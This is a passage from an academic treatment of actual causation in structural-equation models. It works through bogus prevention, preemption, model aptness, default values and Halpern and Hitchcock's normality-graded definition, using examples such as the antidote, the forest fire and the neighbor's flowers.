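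The second premise combines two claims, that people's judgments differ and that the isomorphic models represent both situations well. The Suzy and Billy case shows why the second claim matters. Its three-variable model matched the model of the fire with two sufficient sources until Halpern and Pearl added variables for whose rock hit the bottle. An example is a convincing instance of the problem only if the models still match after such missing variables are added.

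### An antidote with no poison

*Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock 2007) gives both standard examples. In the first, adapted from an example by Hiddleston, an assassin with a lethal poison has a last-minute change of heart and does not poison the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralized any poison, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, most people would say that the antidote did not cause the survival. This kind of case is called bogus prevention.

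Let P be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, G be 1 if the guard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote:

- VS = max(1 − P, G), with actual values P = 0, G = 1 and VS = 1.

The equation for the fire was FF = max(L, MD), with lightning and match both at 1. Replacing the lightning with "no poison", the match with the antidote and the fire with survival gives the same model. Under the original and updated definitions, the match is a cause of the fire because the fire depends on it when there is no lightning. Likewise, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival because, when the assassin poisons the coffee (P = 1), the victim lives with the antidote (G = 1) and dies without it (G = 0).

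### Poison added after the antidote

In Hitchcock's second story, two bodyguards want to look as though they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink. The second then adds poison, but would not have done so without the antidote. The victim drinks the harmless mixture and lives. Most people, "although by no means all", in Halpern and Hitchcock's words, judge that the antidote did not cause the survival, because the poison, the only threat to the victim, would not have been there without the antidote. Hall calls cases like this short circuits.

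The equation for VS is the same as before, but P now stands for the second bodyguard adding the poison and has its own equation, P = G. All three variables have the actual value 1.

The matching case is a simple preemption. An assassin poisons a drink, and a backup would have poisoned it if the assassin had not. Let A be 1 if the assassin poisons the drink, B be 1 if the backup does, and D be 1 if the victim dies. Then B = 1 − A and D = max(A, B). Intuitively, the assassin caused the death.

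| Preemption | Two bodyguards | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Assassin poisons the drink (A) | First bodyguard adds the antidote (G) | 1 |
| Backup poisons the drink (B) | Second bodyguard holds back the poison (1 − P) | 0 |
| Victim dies (D) | Victim survives (VS) | 1 |

Under this matching, B = 1 − A becomes 1 − P = 1 − G, or P = G, and D = max(A, B) becomes VS = max(G, 1 − P). The assassin counts as a cause because the death depends on the assassin when the backup is held to doing nothing. The antidote counts as a cause because, when the poison is held in the drink (P = 1), the victim lives if G = 1 and dies if G = 0.

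### What the modified definition changes

The modified definition allows variables to be frozen only at their actual values, so in bogus prevention the assassin's poisoning the coffee is no longer an allowed contingency. Without poison (P = 0), the victim survives whatever the guard does, so the antidote is not a cause by itself. But the victim would die if P were set to 1 and G to 0, and neither change is enough alone. "No poison and an antidote" is therefore a joint cause of survival, and the antidote is part of it. Halpern finds this "not so unreasonable", since poisoned coffee without an antidote would have been fatal, though he concedes that one might see no need for a cause of something everybody expected.

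This does not solve the problem, because the match is part of a cause of the fire in the same way. If parts of causes count as causes, as Halpern's 2016 book suggests, the antidote caused the survival. If they don't, neither the lightning nor the match caused the fire. Either way, one member of the pair gets the wrong verdict, as the first premise guarantees for any definition of this type.

In the story of the two bodyguards, the modification makes no difference. The contingency freezes P at its actual value, 1, so the antidote is a full cause under all three versions. Halpern accepts this and turns to Halpern and Hitchcock's graded definition for help with both stories. He points out that the witness contradicts the story, because in the witness the second bodyguard adds the poison even though the antidote is missing. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the witness for the assassin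 also contradicts its story: the backup stands idle when the assassin fails to act.

### Adding the neutralization

Perhaps the three-variable model of the coffee is too coarse. In a footnote, Halpern and Hitchcock describe a repair that they call arguably preferable to an appeal to normality. It adds a variable PN for whether a chemical reaction takes place in which the poison is neutralized:

- PN = P × G
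- VS = max(1 − P, PN)

With no poison there is no reaction, so P = 0 and PN = 0. The test of the antidote under the updated definition now goes as follows:

1. For AC2(a), set P = 1 and G = 0. Then PN = 0 and VS = 0, so the victim dies.
2. For AC2(b), return G to 1 and keep P = 1. Then PN = 1 and the victim lives. But restoring PN to its actual value of 0 gives VS = max(0, 0) = 0, and the test fails.

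The antidote is no longer a cause, but the absence of poison is, because adding poison kills the victim when PN is held at 0. Under the modified definition, the antidote is not even part of a cause. Any joint cause that included it would also have to include the absence of poison, which is a cause by itself, so AC3 rules out the combination.

With PN added, the case matches preemption instead of the fire. The absence of poison now corresponds to the assassin's act, and the antidote to the backup's readiness to act. That seems right, since the antidote, like the backup, was available but not needed.

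But adding a variable in the same way gives the wrong answer about the fire. With Halpern's extra variable "match only", the lightning is a cause and the match has no part in causing the fire. "Match only" plays the same role for the lightning and the match as PN does for the absence of poison and the antidote, so the enlarged models are isomorphic, as the small ones were. Both cases now get the verdict that suits the coffee, whereas the small models gave both the one that suits the fire.

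Anyone who adopts the repair must therefore explain why a good model of the coffee contains PN and a good model of the fire can omit "match only". A natural explanation is that neutralization is a chemical event, and the antidote can save the victim only through it. "Match only" is not an event on the way from the match to the fire, because a dropped match sets the trees alight whether or not lightning also strikes. This explanation is sensible, but it rests on which variables stand for real processes, and the equations don't settle that.

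The repair fails for the two bodyguards. The antidote did neutralize the poison, so PN = 1. Holding P at 1 and removing the antidote gives PN = 0 and VS = 0, so the antidote still counts as a full cause. Leaving out a variable doesn't solve the problem either. Without P, the victim survives in the model whatever the first bodyguard does, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. But if the backup is left out of the preemption story, the victim dies whatever the assassin does, and the assassin is wrongly ruled out as a cause.

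Someone who wants to rely only on the equations here would do better to question the judgment about the case. A minority apparently thinks the victim is alive because the antidote neutralized the poison in the drink, and that view is not obviously mistaken.

### Five votes and three rules

Adding variables for the mechanism can also turn a non-cause into a cause. In the ranch example from Glymour and colleagues, the first two voters choose a round-up and win, although the other three vote against it. Halpern thinks the second vote should be a cause, but under the modified definition it is one only if the model includes variables for the mechanism.

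His remedy is to add a variable for each rule: M₁ for agreement between the first two voters, M₂ for the last four agreeing against the first, and M₃ for the majority. Each variable is 1 if its rule applies and favors the round-up, 0 if it applies and favors staying, and 2 if it does not apply. The first rule that applies determines the outcome. The actual values are M₁ = 1, M₂ = 2 and M₃ = 0. If the second voter switches, the first two no longer agree and the last four do, so M₁ = 2, M₂ = 1 and the round-up still goes ahead. But if M₂ is frozen at its actual value of 2, the majority decides and everyone stays at the campfire, so the second vote is now a cause.

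As with Weslake's lamp, the answer depends on how one describes the mechanism. For all 32 ways of voting, the ranch's three rules give the same outcome as a single rule, under which the first voter's choice wins unless the second voter and exactly two of the other three oppose it. Suppose the model replaces M₁, M₂ and M₃ with one variable for "the first voter is overruled". If the second voter switches, all three of the others also oppose the first voter, so that variable stays at 0 and the first voter still wins. Freezing it at 0 changes nothing, and the second vote is not a cause by itself. Halpern's three variables are the better choice if the ranchers really apply three rules in turn, but the voting record would look the same if they did not.

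### Standards for an apt model

A model is apt if its variables suit the situation it represents. Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, look for better models as a general policy. Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* reports their view that when we judge two cases differently even though their models are isomorphic, we should suspect that at least one model is not apt, and replace it.

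They argue against the main alternative, definitions that give each variable a default value. They think defaults are unnecessary once the models are right, and unclear because they rest on notions of normality with several conflicting standards. If norms sway people's causal judgments, they suggest, that may be a bias interfering with a concept of cause that doesn't involve norms. In their view, defaults also "come close to a free parameter", which lets theorists get whatever result they want.

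The policy needs rules for choosing variables. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, surveys the rules in the literature and attributes versions of these four to Blanchard and Schaffer, among others:

- **Distinctness.** Values of different variables must be able to occur together, as far as logic and metaphysics are concerned.
- **Serious possibilities.** A variable should not have values that we are unwilling to take seriously.
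- **Intrinsic values.** A value should stand for how something is in itself. Without this rule, a philosopher alive today has the property of being such that Socrates died in Athens, and a model could make that property a cause of Plato's grief.
- **Stability.** Verdicts should not flip merely because somebody adds or removes a variable.

The rule about intrinsic values is probably too strict. Socrates' death made Xanthippe a widow, which is a fact about her relation to him, and McDonald notes that becoming a widow could make someone sad.

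Blanchard and Schaffer use serious possibilities to explain why we blame a gardener for dead flowers and not the Queen of England, although the flowers would have lived if either had watered them. The gardener watering them is a serious possibility and the Queen watering them is not, so no apt model has a variable for her watering. The rule helps less with the coffee example, since poisoning by a man who has brought poison is a serious possibility. Stability shows that something is wrong, because adding PN reverses the verdict of the older definitions, but it does not show which model to keep.

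The distinctness rule is more useful. If "match only" means a match without lightning, it cannot be 1 when the lightning variable is 1, so the rule excludes it from the model of the fire. PN narrowly passes. P stands for the assassin's own act, so the poison could be neutralized when P = 0, but only if someone else had poisoned the coffee.

In Hall's railway story, an engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives as it would have on the left-hand track. Halpern compares three models of the story.

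| Variables for the tracks | Is the flip a cause of the arrival? Original and updated versions | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| One variable for which track the train takes | no | no |
| One variable per track for whether it is blocked | yes | no |
| One variable per track for whether the train is on it | yes | yes |

In the last model, if we freeze "train on the left-hand track" at 0, then without the flip the train is on neither track and never arrives. The equations are again those of preemption, with the left-hand track as the backup. Whether the two track variables are distinct depends on whether we treat the number of trains as fixed. If there can be only one train, it cannot be on both tracks at once, so distinctness seems to rule the model out. But McDonald observes that there could have been a second train, and then both tracks could be occupied. McDonald proposes that a model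 is accurate only relative to such a choice of background possibilities. This leaves open whether some choices are correct and others wrong.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, are less troubled by choices of this kind. Once someone has selected the variables, the world determines which equations hold among them, and experiments can in principle check those equations. The selection is partly subjective, so judgments of actual causation are too. A traffic engineer may attribute a serious car crash to the design of the road, a sociologist to the pub nearby and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup, and each can have a correct model. However, Halpern and Hitchcock expect modelers to justify their choices. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes must be able to defend a model on which the brakes caused the accident, and the other side must know what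 counts as a legitimate attack on it.

That tolerance doesn't help anyone who thinks there is a single right answer about what caused the crash. Gallow (2021), in *A model-invariant theory of causation*, argues that a theory's verdict on whether one event caused another should stay the same when an inessential variable is removed from the model.

Much then depends on which variables are inessential. McDonald explains Gallow's answer by distinguishing two kinds of intermediate variable. A variable fully mediates between X and Z if X affects Z only through it. Such a variable can be removed without making the model inapt. A variable partially mediates if X also affects Z directly, and then it has to stay. In the coffee case, PN partially mediates between the poison and the survival, because the poison affects the victim both directly and through the reaction, so dropping PN from an apt model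 leaves an inapt one. McDonald also requires a model to include any variable that would partially mediate between variables already in it, and argues that this rule, called Evident Mediation, removes the need for normality in the definition.

The argument looks good for bogus prevention, provided that distinctness stops "match only" from counting as part of the fire. It achieves less for the two bodyguards. A model that includes PN is no longer isomorphic to the three-variable model of the assassin and the backup, so a definition based on the equations could in principle distinguish the two cases. But every version of the HP definition still counts the antidote as a cause, so distinguishing them would require a different definition as well as a better model.

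Modeling can replace defaults only if the standard for a good model is independent of the verdicts the model is supposed to deliver. Otherwise theorists can choose variables as freely as they can choose defaults. McDonald reports that, beyond basic accuracy, no rule for selecting variables is universally accepted. Fischer argues that the rule about serious possibilities reintroduces normality under another name. Suppose someone oddly believes that watering the flowers is the Queen's job and not the gardener's. Following the rule, this person builds a model in which only the Queen's inaction can be a cause, so the belief distorts the model as well as the verdict. If normality has to be included, Fischer would rather keep it in the defaults, where others can see it and disagree with it.

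Blanchard and Schaffer could reply that what we can seriously imagine differs from what is normal or proper. We can imagine a gardener watering plants even if she never waters anything. But they would then need a way to identify serious possibilities that does not depend on the modeler's attitudes, at least if actual causation is to be a fact independent of us. Even Gallow, who sets the strictest requirements for how a theory handles adding or removing variables, does not rely on variables and equations alone. In the draft *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, a causal model also specifies which values of its variables are defaults.

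## Definitions that give each variable a default value

A variable's default value is the one it has when nothing interferes, and its other values are deviant. In the story of the unneeded antidote, the absence of poison and the victim's survival are naturally defaults. In the forest fire with two sufficient sources, the lightning, the match and the fire are all deviant. The two models have equations of the same form but different defaults, so a definition that uses defaults can count the match as a cause but not the antidote.

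Hall (2007) regards the lack of a distinction between default and deviant values as the most philosophically interesting fault of the standard accounts in *Structural Equations and Causation*. Gallow (2023) agrees in *How to trace a causal process* that a theory of causation needs something like this distinction. Nappo (2016) criticizes the arguments that Halpern and others have given for adding it in *Causal Models and Default*.

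### Where defaults come from

The simplest proposal treats absences as defaults and positive events as deviations, but it is not always clear whether something is an absence or a positive event. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath, which could be something she does or just the absence of breathing.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that only changes of state are events, so a lightning strike is an event but the presence of oxygen in the air is not. A model can represent this view by taking a system's state at some starting time as its default.

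For Hitchcock, the default is the value we would expect if we knew of no intervening causes. This is usually a state that persists by itself. In Newtonian physics an undisturbed body keeps its velocity, so its default velocity is whatever it had a moment earlier. If Aristotle had been right, the default would be rest. Most people would take being alive as a person's default, but a physiologist, who knows how much work the body does to stay alive, might choose death. In a model of Jesus raising Lazarus, the default is that Lazarus stays dead. A default can also be an active process. For example, if a poison kills only because digestion carries it into the blood, working digestion is the default.

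Finally, defaults can come from norms, which include what usually happens, how a heart or an engine is supposed to work, and what morality, the law or an office policy requires.

These bases can conflict. Suppose that someone lights a match in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, but does today, and a fire starts. The oxygen is deviant by the norm for the chamber, but a default by the starting state, because it was there before the match was lit. Halpern and Hitchcock think that people can defend and criticize such choices on rational grounds, as lawyers do, and leave open which considerations should prevail. The definitions below also leave this open, so their verdicts are only as well justified as the defaults one chooses.

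### Changing which counterfactuals are true

The philosopher Peter Menzies, in papers of 2004 and 2007, put defaults into the counterfactuals themselves. Where Lewis looks to the worlds closest to the actual one, Menzies puts normal worlds at the center. In these worlds the system starts out as it actually did and runs its course without interference. A counterfactual is then true if its consequent holds in all the most normal worlds where its antecedent does. An event c makes a difference to an event e if two counterfactuals are true:

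- if c had happened, e would have happened;
- if c had not happened, e would not have happened.

On Lewis's theory, the counterfactual "if c had happened, e would have happened" is true whenever c and e both happened, because no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world itself. On Menzies's theory, it can be false even when both happened.

Suppose a fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, F = min(M, O). By default there is oxygen but no lit match, so there is no fire. In the most normal worlds with a lit match there is oxygen, and so a fire. Without the match there is no fire, so the match makes a difference. Without oxygen there would also be no fire, but in the most normal worlds with oxygen nobody lights a match. "If there had been oxygen, there would have been a fire" is therefore false, and the oxygen is only a background condition.

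The test also gives different results for the forest fire and coffee examples. In the most normal worlds without the lightning, there is no match either, so there is no fire. The lightning therefore makes a difference to the fire, and so does the match. In the most normal worlds without the antidote, there is no poison, so the victim still lives and the antidote makes no difference to survival.

However, the test fails as a complete definition of actual causation because of preemption cases. If Billy throws and everything else is as normal as possible, Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock shatters the bottle. If he does not throw, the bottle stays whole. Billy's throw therefore passes the test, although his rock never actually touched the bottle. The test needs a further condition about the process that actually occurred.

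The definition also rejects some but-for causes. When the forest fire needs both lightning and a match, the most normal worlds with lightning have no match and hence no fire, so the lightning makes no difference. The same reasoning rules out the match. One could reply that difference-making is relative to a model, and that someone who asks about the match takes the lightning as part of the starting state. But if the lightning is part of the starting state when either source is enough, the match makes no difference, and the definition no longer handles overdetermination correctly.

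Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, proposes a single theory of counterfactuals to cover both defaults and structural equations. Hall, Hitchcock and Halpern instead use the equations alone to determine which counterfactuals are true, and use defaults only to determine which of these counterfactuals are relevant to causation.

### Switching events off

Hall tests dependence in a "reduction" of the actual situation. A reduction keeps the equations and changes the context so that every variable has either its actual value or its default value. One may therefore switch off things that happened, but may not let anything new happen. X = x is a cause of φ in context u if there is a context u′ such that:

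- (M, u′) is a reduction of (M, u) in which X = x and φ still hold;
- (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ for some other value x′.

In this version of the assassin and backup example, the variable R represents whether the backup is ready to act. The equations are B = (1 − A) × R and D = max(A, B). Every default is 0, and the actual values are A = 1, R = 1, B = 0 and D = 1.

1. To test the assassin, switch off the backup's readiness, so that R = 0. Now A = 1, B = 0 and D = 1, and each variable has its actual or its default value. With A set to 0 the victim lives, so the assassin's act is a cause.
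2. To test the backup's readiness, one would have to switch off the assassin. But then B = 1, and the backup did not actually poison the drink, nor is poisoning it the default. This is not a reduction, so the readiness is not a cause.

The ban on new events thus plays the role that AC2(b) plays in the older HP definitions. It also keeps protection against a threat that never existed from counting as a cause. In Hall's example, police watch a house, no thieves come, and the family sleeps peacefully. The family's sleep would depend on the police only if there were thieves, and no reduction contains any, so the police are not a cause of it. The unneeded antidote in the story of the two bodyguards is likewise not a cause. The poison follows the antidote automatically, so the only reduction that contains the antidote is the actual situation, where the victim's survival does not depend on it.

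Hitchcock (2009) replied to Hall in a paper of the same title, *Structural Equations and Causation*. He defended the structural-equations approach and gave six counterexamples to Hall's theory. Halpern found the problems serious enough to leave the theory out of his own comparison of definitions.

One problem is that the definition counts every but-for cause, because the actual situation is a reduction of itself. The Queen's failure to water the gardener's flowers is then as much a cause of their death as the gardener's failure. The theory also has trouble when the backup is normal. Suppose a caretaker opens a gate by hand at 6:59, and a time lock that works every morning would otherwise have opened it at 7:00. The lock's working order is a default, so no reduction removes it. The gate would be open at 7:00 whatever the caretaker did, so his act does not count as a cause. If someone had set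 the lock specially for that morning, a reduction could remove that setting, and the caretaker's act would count as a cause. It is hard to see why the caretaker's role should depend on whether the lock was set specially.

Hall's paper also describes the H-account, a variant of the HP definition without defaults. According to Halpern, it counts X = x as a cause of Y = y if there is a causal path from X to Y and a setting of variables off the path that leaves every variable on the path at its actual value and under which Y depends on X.

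Halpern objects that the second condition is too strict in the vote-counting machine example, which is also a counterexample to Pearl's causal beam definition. The result depends on one vote only if the other is removed, which lowers the count M from 2 to 1. But M lies on the only path from either vote to the result, so neither vote counts as a cause under this condition.

The machine is also a problem for reductions. If one of the votes is switched off, M becomes 1, which is neither its actual value nor its default, 0. Hall's theory can count the votes as causes only if reductions may include values that are merely closer to the default than the actual ones.

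### Networks that need nothing from outside

Hitchcock uses defaults to decide when the but-for test is reliable. He starts from a restricted version of Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, which says that a variable should have its default value whenever all the other variables in its equation have theirs. An exception shows that the model leaves something out.

The network connecting X to Y contains X, Y and every variable on a path between them. It is self-contained if every variable in it that depends on others in the network takes its default value whenever those others do, with variables outside the network kept at their actual values. Hitchcock's principle is then:

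- If the network connecting X to Y is self-contained, X = x is a cause of Y = y if and only if Y depends counterfactually on X.

In Hitchcock's example of an omission, an assassin poisons the coffee (P = 1), a bodyguard withholds the antidote (G = 0), and the victim dies, with D = P ∧ ¬G. The death depends on both. The network {P, D} is self-contained, because without poison nobody dies, so the poisoning is a cause. The network {G, D} is not self-contained, because D is deviant even though G has its default value. The principle therefore does not settle whether the bodyguard's omission is a cause. Hitchcock calls this kind of dependence parasitic, since it exists only because the assassin poisoned the coffee, and he takes no position on whether it is causation.

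The same distinction applies to a bodyguard whose antidote is too weak to save the victim but makes the death painless. D is 0 if the victim survives, 1 if the death is painful and 2 if it is painless, so D = P × (G + 1). The poisoning is a cause of the painless death. The antidote affects the manner of death, but the victim would have died without it, so D's dependence on G is parasitic.

For the cases with matching equations, the principle divides the work:

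| Case | Is the network self-contained? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Match, with lightning also sufficient | no: without the match there is still a fire | none |
| Unneeded antidote | yes | not a cause |
| Assassin with a backup | no: without the assassin the backup acts | none |
| Two bodyguards, antidote then poison | yes | not a cause |

Where the principle does not settle whether something is a cause, Hitchcock turns to one of the more elaborate counterfactual theories. Under the updated HP definition, for example, the match and the assassin's act are causes, as they should be. The caretaker's opening of the gate is also a cause, since the time lock would act without him and the network is not self-contained.

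The drawback is that the theory has two parts. Hitchcock calls it "rather disjunctive" and doubts that even his principle holds without exception. He claims that people are strongly inclined to judge in line with it. He suspects that these judgments reflect several considerations that can conflict, rather than a single coherent concept. This will disappoint anyone who wants to know what causation is, rather than what leads people to speak of it.

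### Ranking whole worlds

Halpern (2008) objects to giving each variable its own default, because what is normal often depends on the rest of the situation. For example, it is normal for a doctor to treat patients assigned to her but abnormal for her to treat another doctor's. Hitchcock's rule for velocity already lets one variable's default depend on another variable, but Halpern's solution is more general. He uses a ranking function κ, which gives each world (a complete assignment of values to the variables) a number from 0 upward or infinity, with higher numbers for less normal worlds. "If p, then typically q" is true if q holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds where p holds.

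The definition is the updated HP definition with an addition to AC2(a). Writing s_u for the actual world, there must be a world s such that:

- X = x′ and W = w hold in s, and κ(s) ≤ κ(s_u).

Only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened may show that something is a cause. Halpern took the idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they change its exceptional features more readily than its routine ones. He considered requiring contingencies to be strictly more normal than what actually happened. But under that rule, if a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5 and all voting patterns are equally normal, no vote is a cause of the victory.

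In his main example, Billy is ill in a hospital with 100 doctors. Only doctor 1 is assigned to treat him, and she forgets. Any of the other doctors could have treated him, so without a ranking all 100 omissions are causes of Billy still being ill the next day.

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him | 0 |
| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him (the actual case) | 2 |
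| One doctor is assigned and a different one treats him | 3 |

The world would have had rank 1 if doctor 1 had treated Billy and rank 3 if doctor 2 had, so doctor 1's omission is a cause and doctor 2's is not.

Read literally, though, the clause still makes doctor 2's failure to treat Billy a cause. It requires only some world of rank 2 or lower in which she treats him, and the world where she is assigned to him and treats him has rank 1. To get Halpern's verdict, s must be the world that the intervention produces, with doctor 1 still assigned. Halpern and Hitchcock state this explicitly in their later definition.

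Unlike the plain HP definitions, this one can reject but-for causes. Halpern uses this in the example of the two bodyguards. He doubts that adding the antidote causes the other man to add the poison, and thinks it only creates circumstances in which the man is willing to add it. He would therefore replace the equation P = G with the statement that the other man does not normally add poison when there is no antidote. The victim's survival then depends directly on the antidote, since removing the antidote would leave the poison in place. Only the ranking keeps the antidote from being a cause, by making poison without antidote less normal than the two together. The same fact can appear in the equations or in the ranking, which weakens the idea that the equations record objective structure and the defaults everything else.

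### The antidote on a single scale

In the coffee example, Halpern gives rank 0 to a world with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to a world with just one of them, and rank 2 to a world with both. He concludes that the unneeded antidote is not a cause, because the contingency with poison is less normal than the actual world.

His own numbers do not give this result. The actual world, which contains only the antidote, has rank 1, and so does the witness, which contains only the poison. Since the clause accepts ties, the antidote counts as a cause. A strict inequality would exclude it but would also bring back the problem with the 6–5 election.

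On a single scale of normality, either two worlds are equally normal or one is more normal than the other. The antidote therefore fails to be a cause only if the world with only the poison ranks as less normal than the world with only the antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock revisit the case and say that this ordering "does not seem so natural." Each of these worlds departs from the defaults in one respect, and the two departures are different acts by different people.

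The verdict would rest on the wrong fact even if one defended the ordering on the grounds that poisoning someone is wrong and adding an antidote is not. If the ordering ranked actions by frequency, and bodyguards used the antidote less often than assassins used poison, the antidote would become a cause of the survival, even though the cup would still contain no poison for it to neutralize.

Halpern and Hitchcock therefore replace the ranking function with a partial ordering, which allows two worlds to be incomparable. They then don't have to decide whether the world with only the poison is more or less normal than the world with only the antidote. A witness must be at least as normal as the actual world, and an incomparable world is not, so the antidote is not a cause.

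## Halpern and Hitchcock's graded definition

Halpern and Hitchcock use the normality ordering to determine both whether an event is a cause and how good a cause it is. A world less normal than the actual one cannot serve as a witness, which can rule out an event as a cause. Causes are then graded by how normal their witnesses are. Halpern and Hitchcock first published the definition in 2014, a year before the modified version of the HP definition, so it builds on the updated version.

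### Worlds, an ordering and one added clause

An extended causal model (S, F, ⪰) is a causal model with a normality ordering ⪰ on worlds. S lists the variables and their possible values, and F contains the equations. A world assigns a value to every endogenous variable and need not satisfy the equations. For example, in the model where a match alone can start a forest fire, "match dropped, no lightning, no fire" is still a world, since an intervention could produce it.

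The expression s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. The relation is a partial preorder, so every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. If s ⪰ s′ but not s′ ⪰ s, then s is strictly more normal, written s ≻ s′. If both hold, the worlds are equally normal, written s ≡ s′. If neither holds, they are incomparable, which means that the person judging is not prepared to rank one above the other or to call them equal.

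AC1, AC2(b) and AC3 stay as they are in the updated definition. Only AC2(a) gains a clause. With s_u for the actual world, it now requires that:

- (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, and
- the world that results from this intervention is at least as normal as s_u.

A candidate cause can have several witnesses. A witness is best if no other witness for the same candidate is strictly more normal, and a candidate can have more than one best witness because some witnesses are incomparable. Halpern and Hitchcock grade causes by their best witnesses. They expect people to be more willing to call an event a cause the more normal its best witness is compared with those of its rivals. An event can therefore become less of a cause because a rival becomes more of one. The grades rank causes without assigning them numbers, and two causes whose best witnesses are incomparable are not ranked against each other.

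The same method works for other definitions. In Hall's theory, for example, the witness is the world that results from changing the candidate cause in a reduction of the actual situation.

### From typical values to normal worlds

Ranking all the worlds one by one is impractical. A doctor who considers five yes-or-no variables for a patient's headache already faces 32 worlds, which can be put in strict order in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, therefore build the ordering from judgments about single variables. They call the values of variables typical or atypical, and reserve "normal" for whole worlds. A prosecutor in an arson case would also argue point by point, saying that nobody could have foreseen lightning, that the law forbids fires at that time of year, and that a match in dry wood can be expected to start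 one.

Each variable gets a table that shows how typical each of its values is, given the values of the variables in its equation. Two default rules fill in most of the tables:

- It is typical for a variable to obey its equation and atypical for it to break it.
- The typicality of one variable's values is incomparable with that of another's, unless someone states otherwise.

In the forest fire example, where either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, one then needs to add only that lightning and a dropped match are each atypical. A world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and none has a less typical one. If each world has a more typical value for some variable, the two are incomparable. The most normal world has no lightning, no match and no fire. The two worlds with a fire and only one source are less normal than that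 and incomparable with each other. The world with both sources and a fire is less normal than either. A world with lightning but no fire is less normal than an otherwise identical world with a fire, because it violates the equation for the fire.

We can also compare typicality across variables. Suppose arson is more atypical than lightning, and the absence of arson is more typical than the absence of lightning. A fire from lightning alone is then more normal than a fire from a match alone. Halpern and Hitchcock's general rule for such comparisons needs a small repair. It makes one world at least as normal as another if, for each value in the second, some value in the first is at least as typical. Read literally, this lets us compare one very typical value in the first world with several values in the second. "No match" is at least as typical as both "no match" and "no lightning", so a world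 with lightning and no match would be as normal as a world with neither. Pairing the values one to one avoids this.

### The oxygen, the fire and the coffee

In the example of a lit match in ordinary air, the fire needs both the match and the oxygen, so F = min(M, O). All three HP definitions count both as causes, because the fire would not have happened without either. The new clause compares these worlds:

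| World | Match (M) | Oxygen (O) | Fire (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness for the match | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Actual world | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Witness for the oxygen | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The worlds appear in order of normality, with the most normal at the top. The match is a cause because an unlit match is not unusual, but the oxygen is not a cause because air without oxygen is very unusual. The clause therefore excludes a but-for cause, which none of the HP definitions does by itself.

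In the laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the world with a lit match and no oxygen is more normal than the actual world, so both the match and the oxygen are causes. If the default is instead the chamber's state before anyone lit the match, the original ordering returns, and only the match is a cause.

The fire with two sufficient sources and the coffee with the unneeded antidote have equations of the same form, but they differ in which values are typical. L stands for lightning, MD for the dropped match, P for poison, G for the antidote and VS for survival.

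| Case | Actual world | Witness | Change in typicality | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fire | L = 1, MD = 1, FF = 1 | L = 0, MD = 0, FF = 0 | L and MD become typical | witness is more normal |
| Coffee | P = 0, G = 1, VS = 1 | P = 1, G = 0, VS = 0 | G becomes typical, P becomes atypical | incomparable |

The lightning and the match have the same witness, so both are causes and neither is a better cause than the other. The antidote and the absence of poison also share a witness, but it is not at least as normal as the actual world, so neither is a cause. Nothing in the model then causes the victim's survival, a result that Halpern and Hitchcock do not find especially counterintuitive.

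This verdict requires poisoning to be atypical, and some readers objected that poisoning people is what assassins do. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that it is morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. But suppose the coffee is served at a court where poisoning is common enough to be expected. The witness is then typical in every respect, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival even though nobody poisoned the coffee. In the ordinary case the clause gives the right verdict, but it does so because poisoning is unusual. The obvious reason the antidote is not a cause is that it had nothing to neutralize.

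The case of the two bodyguards takes more work. The second bodyguard adds poison only because the first has added an antidote, so P = G. If the absence of each substance is typical, the witness (no antidote, poison, death) has one atypical value and the actual world has two. The antidote would then be a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock call this a mistake, because P has an equation and one should instead ask how typical it is for P to depend on G in a certain way. From most to least typical, they list:

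1. no poison, whatever the first bodyguard does;
2. poison only if there is an antidote;
3. poison, whatever the first bodyguard does.

These patterns correspond to a second bodyguard whose intentions are good, deceitful or murderous. In the witness he poisons a drink that contains no antidote, which fits only the murderous pattern. The witness is therefore more typical than the actual world in one respect and less typical in another. This makes the two incomparable, so the antidote is not a cause. Adding a variable for his intentions gives the same result through the ordinary rule about obeying equations. Halpern and Hitchcock conjecture that such a variable can always be constructed, but do not guarantee that it will stand for anything real.

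Halpern and Hitchcock need a different exception for the assassin with a backup. If the assassin holds back and the backup also does nothing, the backup breaks the equation B = 1 − A. This world has to count as more normal than the actual one for the assassin's act to be a cause of the death. They justify this ranking by saying that typically nobody poisons a drink. If the model includes a variable for the backup's readiness, the witness can be a world where she is not ready, which breaks no equation. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they rely on knowledge of how people behave that is not in the equations.

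### Four views of a neighbor who does not water the flowers

A homeowner goes on vacation during hot, dry weather. Her neighbor does not water her flowers, and they die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, N be 1 if the neighbor waters the flowers and D be 1 if they die, so D = H × (1 − N). Philosophers agree about this equation but disagree about whether the neighbor's omission caused the deaths. Halpern and Hitchcock represent four views as different orderings of the same three worlds, writing each world as (H, N, D):

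- actual: (1, 0, 1), hot weather, no watering, dead flowers;
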